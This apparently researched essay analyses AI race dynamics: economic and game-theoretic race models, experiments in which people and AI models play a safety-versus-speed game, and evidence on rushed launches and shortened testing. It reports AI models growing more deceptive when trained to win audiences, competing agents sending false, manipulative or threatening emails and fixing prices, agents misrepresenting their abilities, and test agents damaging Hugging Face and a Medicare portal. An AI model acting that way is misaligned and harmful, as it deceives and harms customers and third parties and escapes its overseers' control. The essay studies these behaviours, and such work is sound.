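With two companies, each spends 33% on speed. With five, each spends 44%, and with ten, 47%. The chance of disaster equals that share, so going from two companies to five adds 11 percentage points, while going from five to ten adds only three. If the fuller model behaves similarly, a merger that cuts the number of developers from three to two would reduce the risk more than one that cuts it from ten to nine.

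The second result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is that, above a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose two companies are racing to build AGI, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and each company loses 400 if there is one. Even a company certain to win would expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while its rival continues expects −120. With an even chance of winning, it expects −85 if it stays in, so it stays.

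This could answer Grace's objection that a selfish developer has no reason to race towards a catastrophe, but only if dropping out leaves the danger about as high as before. If the remaining company no longer had to hurry, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 30% to 20%, the company that left would expect −80, which is better than it would expect from staying. An executive who says that quitting would achieve nothing is therefore making a claim about how rivals would respond. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to UChicago Harris, a company that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too.

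Limiting computing power can also make a race more dangerous. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of companies. With few companies, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each company can work on safety as well as speed. Rationing chips to two developers could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

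In some economic models, competition can delay a release as well as hasten it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when companies release a risky product. If the first to release gains an advantage, companies may release too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait for a rival to release first and learn from what goes wrong. For example, a travel firm's developer might wait to see how often a competitor's agents misuse stored cards. Waiting is useful only if something can go wrong without ending the race, which the models of a single catastrophe don't allow.

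### Two countries and the cost of losing control

The same reasoning applies to governments, although a government may fear being dominated by a rival more than a company fears losing sales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant work. The preprint has not gone through peer review. Most of its authors work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

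Each country either races or pauses. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a country that paused wins, there is none. Four numbers determine what they do:

- the capability gap, Δ, between the leading country and the other;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 to 1, where a country that loses safely receives 1 − *W*;
- the cost of losing control of the AI, *C*, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1;
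- the uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome depend less on the gap and on who races.

If two equal countries with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2 both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 68%, and its expected payoff becomes 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 0.76, so each country then prefers to pause if the other does.

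Pausing is harder to justify if the other country races. The country that pauses wins 32% of the time and bears the racer's 15% risk the rest of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15*C*. If it races too, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better only if *C* is above about 2.2.

These boundaries separate three of the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Preemption, below 0.76, both countries race. In Trust, between 0.76 and 2.2, they face a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, above 2.2, each country pauses whatever the other does.

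The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one country to be ahead. The leader pauses while the other races to catch up. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. At that gap, the leader pauses even if its rival races once *C* is above about 0.7. The country behind keeps racing against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 1.6. The table compares the two situations.

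| Cost of losing control, *C* | Equal countries | One country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1.2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 2.0 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 3.0 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. In this one, a lead can reduce or increase the danger. When *C* is 2, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader pauses anyway and the country behind gains too little by racing. When *C* is 1.2, two equal countries that trust each other both pause and face no risk, but if one is ahead, the other races and the chance of catastrophe is about 7%. A columnist in The New Indian Express interprets the 2026 plan to slow AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a response to Subversion.

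A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries for equal countries fall to about 0.2 and 1.2. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the boundaries rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. A more predictable contest encourages racing because skipping safety then improves a country's odds of winning by more. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formulas don't quite capture that, because one of the two countries always wins, however large σ is.

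One of the countries also wins if both pause. The model's "moratorium" is therefore a slow and perfectly safe race, in which each of two equal countries still has an even chance of getting superintelligence. Under a real ban, neither country would get it, and each would compare racing with carrying on as it is now. A government might value carrying on at more than 0.5 if it is content with its position, or at less if it feels threatened, and the boundaries would move accordingly.

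The 15% is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, none of which gave 15% as a result. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

They also argue that countries may be closer to a stable pause than people assume, because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows that more people are worried and that governments were willing to fund research on the problem. It doesn't show that any government's *C* has passed the point where it would pause, since a government that put *C* at 0.5 could sign a declaration and open an institute while continuing to race.

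### Safer methods can invite more racing

In the model of two countries, better safety methods can make a race more dangerous. Suppose again that the countries are equal, with *W* at 1, σ at 0.2 and *C* at 1. While racing carries a 15% risk, a country that races against a pausing rival expects a payoff of about 0.475. Pausing too would give it 0.5, so two countries that trust each other both pause, and the risk is zero.

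Suppose better methods then cut the risk of racing to 5%. Racing now raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to only 56%, because in this model a country gains speed only by giving up safety. But the lower risk outweighs the smaller advantage. A country that races against a pausing rival now has an expected payoff of about 0.506, slightly more than it gets by pausing, so the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race, each with an expected payoff of only 0.425, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 5%.

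The result depends on what the countries were doing before. If they had been racing at a 15% risk, the same improvement would have cut the risk to 5%. Safety research therefore helps most where competitors are already racing, but it can increase the risk where fear of an accident was the main thing holding them back. Even then, in this model, methods that cut the risk of racing to 0.1% would leave at most a 0.1% risk, however eagerly the countries raced.

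The calculation leaves out the time it takes to develop safety methods. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises at its own pace. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The risk grows as that company moves further above the threshold, but each further step adds no more risk than the last and may add less.

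One possible result is that two evenly matched companies both pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race when they are far above it, even though the danger is greater there. A likely reason is that safeguards would take longer to catch up, while going slightly faster adds little to an already high risk. If real companies behaved this way, an agreement to slow down would be easier to reach before capabilities far exceeded the available safeguards.

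Faster safety research does not guarantee that the companies will stop racing. When risk rises in proportion to how far the companies are ahead of safety research, constant racing by both can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. If each company expects the other to race, pausing alone may not reduce the danger enough to be worth the lost position.

### What raises the risk, and what the models leave out

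| Model | What tends to raise the risk | What tends to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More enmity, a smaller lead, usually more teams and more information about capabilities | Skill mattering more than cutting corners |
| Han and colleagues | A close prize, a bigger speed advantage from skipping safety, more competitors | Setbacks likely enough to frighten companies, and inspections if the prize is distant |
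| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More companies sharing the same resources | Believable commitments to go slower, and extra resources if there are few companies |
| Roussel and colleagues | A larger advantage for the winner, a more predictable contest | A higher perceived cost of losing control |

The models agree most that companies and countries take more risks when coming second is much worse than coming first, whether a model represents that difference as enmity, a large prize or a winner's advantage. They agree less about how leads, information and the number of rivals affect the danger. Some models could therefore be used to argue for widening a country's lead or requiring developers to publish their capabilities, and others to argue against these policies.

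All four models have a single finish line, but AI companies release new products every few months. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after that. A company that comes second in July can come first in September, so losing one contest harms it far less than losing a race for superintelligence would. The model by Han and colleagues comes closest to this because it includes revenue in every round, but most of the danger in their results comes from the final prize. If no release is ever final, their long race is a better guide than their short one, and inspections matter more in the long race.

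The models also largely leave out harm to people outside the race while it is under way. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, the disaster comes at the end of the race. Han and colleagues allow setbacks during the race, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows a disaster at any moment, but the competitors bear the losses. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did damage during testing, much of it to others, and OpenAI stayed in the race. Such incidents don't deter a company the way a setback does in these models, unless lawsuits or regulators make it pay.

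Internet access isn't a separate choice in any of these models. Each competitor chooses one level of safety, and more safety always means less speed. A real developer can train quickly with the network off, test in a sandbox and connect only the product it sells. How much it would lose by disconnecting that product depends heavily on the task, since a system can do mathematics almost as well offline but can't book flights. A model that included this might show that competition erodes only the precautions that require developers to give up a lot.

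## Do people and AI models behave as the race models predict?

The competitors in these mathematical models either calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well, but real people may do neither. So Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play the two-company race described earlier, and a follow-up study had AI models play it. Other researchers have tested whether training an AI model to win customers makes it less honest.

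### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each person represented a company and played against an anonymous stranger. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players couldn't plan for a known last round. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

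The maximum chance that a winner would lose everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60% and that a person's taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison. But 69% of that group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

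Fernández Domingos and Han compare these results with an evolutionary model. As in the model by Han and colleagues, players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and they can play Always Safe, Always Unsafe or Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then repeats the rival's last choice. A fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, does the same but starts with Unsafe.

If players reliably copy successful strategies, Always Unsafe dominates when the risk is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. In a reconstruction of this model by Pham and colleagues, the share of Unsafe choices is about 99% at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People showed nothing like that sudden drop. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying much weaker and random switching more common to get closer to people's behaviour. The closer match is only weak support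 for the model, because about half of all choices would be Unsafe even if players picked one of the four strategies at random.

The caution that the model predicts at 90% also has an odd cause, which is that a player can do better by losing on purpose. In a nine-round race against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, because only a player who comes first or ties can suffer a setback. The rival wins the prize but can expect only 11.8 units after allowing for the risk. Losing the race wouldn't protect a real company from a disaster that harmed everyone.

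### What predicted an Unsafe choice

The rival's last choice was the best predictor of a player's choice in the main analysis. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70% chance if the rival had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

People's taste for risk barely predicted how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Pham and colleagues calculate a correlation of −0.015 between this pick and the person's share of Unsafe choices. A single gamble is a crude measure, though, so attitudes to risk may matter in ways it doesn't capture.

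The researchers found these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, so they are better treated as ideas to test in a new experiment than as confirmed results. The estimated size of the rival's influence also depends on the method of analysis. For a player whose own last choice was Safe, the main analysis implies a rise from 50% to about 65% after the rival chooses Unsafe. Giving each pair its own baseline reduces the rise to about 57%, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That second figure may be too low. The software matched strangers at random, so pairs differ partly because their players have already influenced each other, and separate baselines can remove some of that influence from the estimate.

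The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although the paper's title emphasises it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind was associated with a rise from 50% to about 57%. The rise is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

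The experiment also cannot show that competition made people take risks, because everyone had a rival. To test that, researchers would need a comparison group that made the same choices for the same prize without a rival.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published results for seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against itself. Fernández Domingos and Han both co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83% of the time (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on average, compared with 56% for people. The table shows the shares at each level of risk for five of the models, ordered by how often each player chose Unsafe when the risk was 60%.

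| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong copying | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People, from the second round | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

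Claude Opus 5 behaved differently from all of these. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its average of 33% implies that it nearly always chose Safe at 60% risk too. That is the best joint policy for two players who stick to one choice, because they both earn more by choosing Unsafe only when the maximum risk is below about 13%. Two copies of Opus 5 therefore did roughly what two companies would agree to do if they could rely on each other. These races don't show what Opus 5 would do against a rival that exploited its caution.

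People were much more varied than any one model. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the opening rounds into groups of similar play and found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among people. Every race that Opus 5 played fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it played differently, in that knowing its rival's last choice helped little in predicting its own next choice.

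Results for races with three, four and five players are available only for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although one might expect that from race models in which more rivals mean more danger. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

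These results matter if companies ask AI models for strategic advice, because a model's answer may depend heavily on how the company describes itself. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the executive's attitude to risk. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the sentence described the executive as very bold rather than very cautious. If an executive calls the company bold and asks whether to delay a release, the model's recommendation might mostly reflect that description.

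The model may also misunderstand the situation. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it correctly predicted how a choice would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Frontier models may do far better, but Pham and colleagues report this test only for Qwen.

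If rivals consulted the same model, their decisions might also become more alike. Two companies might both slow down when the danger was high if their model behaved like Opus 5, or both hurry if it behaved like Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. This is speculation, because the models in the study made the choices themselves, whereas a manager can reject a model's advice or keep asking until it gives the answer they want.

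### Models trained to win an audience

The race gives players a choice labelled Unsafe, but the AI models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) are not offered such a choice. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model was then trained on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

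The researchers compared each trained model with its original version on new material. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false product claims, disinformation, populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The table gives some of the results, with gains in wins measured in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Training | Gain in wins | Harm measured | Before | After |
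|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Preferred message | 0.1 | False product claims | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

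Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's social media disinformation nearly tripled, the largest relative increase. Many of the percentage increases reflect small absolute changes because the starting rates were low. Qwen's 57% rise in false product claims, for instance, means about 15 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements against human labels, but used only 20 examples for each type of harm, too few to show how reliably it detects such rare harms.

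The paper's summary also pairs figures from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the larger sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in deception. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

These details weaken the idea that models become more successful by becoming less honest. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, while Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, populism and false product claims still rose, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

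El and Zou also tested one of the gains on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the simulated audience was a fair guide to what people like, but not that people liked the descriptions because they were misleading, or that they would buy from the same seller again after finding out.

The experiment also involves less competition than its title suggests. A model's message competes with another message, but no rival company adapts to it or permanently takes customers away. A monopoly that trained its model to get more clicks could produce the same result.

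### Later experiments with competing models

Later studies have extended this work without repeating its training. The closest, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 frontier models running competing vending machines for a simulated year. The researchers didn't train them to win, and the instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deception. Of 2,583 emails between the models, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices.

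About two-thirds of these emails made false claims, though many of those may have been mistakes. The main analysis found no clear intention to mislead in the reasoning summaries available for 131 of them, but such summaries can leave things out. As in the race between people, models responded to the other side's behaviour. A model that had recently received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of replying with one. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, which gives little support to the idea that models behave worse when they are losing. Li and colleagues also compared models with and without competitors, but only on profits, not honesty.

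Experiments on bidding and bargaining suggest that deception is common but doesn't always benefit the agents that use it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites work in which agents rewrote their own instructions, began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't improve its chances of winning. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents deceived strategically, and warns that agents could do the same when companies train them to maximise financial returns.

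### How far this carries over to companies

A player in the human experiment could lose only a few pounds and would never meet the same rival again, whereas a frontier developer could lose billions and has to face its rivals, customers and regulators again after the next release. The developer's lawyers may also stop a release that a single executive would have approved. But larger stakes don't necessarily make a company more careful. Its investors may own shares in many companies and be willing to let one take a large gamble, and its managers may gain more from success than they would lose from failure.

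The players also couldn't talk to each other. Companies can negotiate, lobby for rules or hire each other's safety staff. Simulation games, in which experts play the leaders of companies and governments, can include such moves. Fernández Domingos and Han cite one article on the method, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025). These games are useful for discovering moves that a two-button experiment leaves out. They are less useful for estimating how often real companies would make those moves, because the organisers decide the consequences and the players don't face them in real life.

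Of the findings about people, the one most likely to apply to companies is that people respond to what a rival has just done. This fits earlier research on repeated games, in which people often copy the other player's last move. But players in the race game could see after every round whether their rival had been careful. Companies can see when a rival releases a model and how it scores, but usually not which tests the rival skipped. A company could therefore mistake a rival's efficiency for carelessness and cut its own testing in response.

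## Has competition between companies changed what they release and how they test it?

Companies learn about each other's progress mostly from product launches, and since 2023 they have launched many products that connect AI to the internet. The table lists eight, each with the first comparable product that a rival released or announced. Deciding which products are comparable takes some judgement. For example, Anthropic's computer use feature let developers have Claude operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, while OpenAI's Operator was a browser agent for ChatGPT's highest-paying subscribers.

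| Launch | First match by a rival | Days | Risks the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | Google's Bard opens, 21 March 2023 | 42 | Answers could contain mistakes |
| ChatGPT plugins, 23 March 2023 | Bard Extensions, 19 September 2023 | 180 | Testers had found routes to prompt injection and fraudulent emails |
| Claude's computer use, 22 October 2024 | OpenAI's Operator, 23 January 2025 | 93 | Frequent errors and prompt injection |
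| Operator, 23 January 2025 | Google's Project Mariner for subscribers, 20 May 2025 | 117 | Followed planted instructions in 23% of test scenarios, before a separate monitor checked for them |
| Claude's web search, 20 March 2025 | ChatGPT could already browse | None | Anthropic supplied citations so that users could check answers |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Claude for Chrome, 26 August 2025 | 40 | Prompt injection, and possible help with biological weapons |
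| ChatGPT Atlas, a browser, 21 October 2025 | Microsoft's expanded Copilot Mode, 23 October 2025 | 2 | Hidden instructions could hijack the agent, and safeguards wouldn't stop every attack |
| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, 12 January 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, announced 9 March 2026 | 56 | Could delete files or follow planted instructions |

Excluding web search, companies took an average of 76 days to match a competitor's launch. The average could be similar even if companies ignored each other. For example, if a company has three competitors that each release an agent about every six months, at random times, the next competing launch will come about two months after its own, on average.

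The shortest gap, two days, is the least convincing evidence of a response, because a browser's features take longer than that to build. Microsoft had offered an earlier Copilot Mode since July, the month Perplexity released its own AI browser, Comet. A rival's launch can change when a company announces a product much more easily than what the company has built.

Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Reuters described Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as an answer to Astra's success. Anthropic could hardly have planned and trained the model in the 19 days between the two releases, but it could have brought the release forward, and much of the safety testing takes place in the last few weeks before a release.

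Anthropic stayed at the frontier despite a long delay in releasing web search. It added the feature to Claude 728 days after OpenAI first let some ChatGPT users browse, and it released computer use before web search.

Developers have also become more specific about the risks. Microsoft gave a general warning in 2023. By August 2025, Anthropic had reported that planted instructions, known as prompt injection, succeeded in 23.6% of its tests of Claude for Chrome without new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. It limited the first release to 1,000 subscribers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem the day after Atlas came out. The companies knew of the problem and released the products anyway, but the launch dates alone don't show whether they would have waited without rivals.

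### How Google came to release Bard

News reports from the time show more of what happened inside the companies behind Bing Chat and Bard. Google had presented a chatbot model called LaMDA in May 2021 but hadn't released it as a general assistant. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, then head of AI, defended the company's caution. Dean said Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. About a week later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

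Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented Bing Chat, which combined live web search with a model from OpenAI. At the Microsoft event, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "The race starts today." He told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond and that he wanted "people to know that we made them dance."

Problems with both products appeared within days. On 8 February, Reuters pointed out that a Google advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Bing Chat became hostile in some long conversations and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. Microsoft wrote that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the product for general conversation. On 17 February, it limited each conversation to five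 questions. A longer trial with ordinary users might have revealed the problem before the launch.

Google opened Bard to its first public users on 21 March. Nico Grant and Karen Weise later reported in The New York Times that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch that month because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported for Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had overruled a risk assessment in which members of her team found Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that senior leaders had made the decision and approved only a limited, experimental launch.

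Microsoft's executives felt the same urgency. In a March email quoted by Grant and Weise, Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to launch a new kind of product wins in the long term "just because they got started first".

His theory didn't work out for Bing. Microsoft released its chatbot six weeks before Google released its own, but at the end of 2023 Bing had 3.4% of the global search market, less than one percentage point more than before the chatbot, according to the web analytics company StatCounter.

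Google's behaviour is strong evidence that a rival can lead a company to lower its standards for release. Google had held back similar technology for about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, then released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months afterwards. New technology alone doesn't explain that change well. But ChatGPT's release had also shown Google that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. Google might have relaxed its standards even without a competitor if a trial of its own had shown the same thing. That would better explain Google's decision to build Bard than its decision to overrule reviewers who had objected to Bard specifically.

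### Did companies cut their testing?

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months previously. She cited eight people with knowledge of the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

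OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is plausible, since software can run thousands of tests overnight. But if the old methods take two months to find a danger, the new ones must work about nine times as fast to find it within a week. Automated tests may be that fast for questions with known answers, but they help less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

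More frequent releases can also shorten the testing of each model without reducing the total amount of testing. A company that tests all year can spend 12 months testing each model if it releases one a year, but only two months if it releases six. Each new model may differ less from the one before, so a fair comparison would measure how much testing a company did for each new ability. No company publishes that.

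DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, on 20 January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and said OpenAI would release some products sooner in response: "we will pull up some releases." On 2 February, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that spends several minutes reading websites and then writes a report. Altman hadn't said which releases he meant, so deep research may have been ready anyway. OpenAI published the agent's system card, which describes its safety tests and known risks, on 25 February, so subscribers could use the agent for 23 days before they could read about its tests.

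Google and xAI also published late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card about six weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

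Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called one Grok release "utterly reckless" because it lacked a public system card and thorough safety evaluations, according to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*. He was criticising a competitor, but anyone could check whether a system card had been published. A missing card doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer also quoted by The Vanguard, wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished. He described building Codex in a seven-week sprint and saw a three-way race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

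OpenAI also made part of its safety policy depend on what its rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause shows that OpenAI's leaders expected competition to put pressure on them to loosen their rules, but it doesn't show that the company ever relaxed a safeguard for this reason.

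### What employees have reported

Better evidence appeared in September 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

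This is close to the evidence missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their incidents. It shows managers choosing a release date over a precaution that staff had asked for, but not who set the date or whether they had a rival in mind. Companies without competitors also have deadlines, and executives may want revenue by the end of a quarter regardless of what rivals are doing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Frenkel and colleagues that the trouble was partly specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training practices. Anthropic and Google face much the same competition, so a large difference between the three companies' incident records would suggest that management matters as well as competition. OpenAI has had the most known incidents, but the companies may not have searched equally hard for them. Competition can also cause bad security.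 Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, said OpenAI had focused more on beating competitors than on securing its systems.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month attracted far more attention. He had worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026)). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026)).

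Coxon was more cautious in what he said about testing, telling Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some researchers believe about the race, but it only very weakly suggests that Anthropic had already cut its testing. He had worked there for only four months, in a job that may have given him little insight into release decisions.

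Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate Anthropic's importance, since he left two months before he would have received any shares. He did still own shares in OpenAI. His critics regard his departure as part of a campaign for rules that would favour the biggest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He rejects the label "whistleblower", saying he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

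In the same interview, Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's view of its rivals adds to the pressure that the rivals themselves create. Talk of a race could make developers in a stag hunt less careful in the same way. Anthropic has said that it is taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

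### How close is the competition?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that tests a finished model for three more months can expect the lead to change about twice in that time, so a model that would have been the best in the world may be third by the time it is released.

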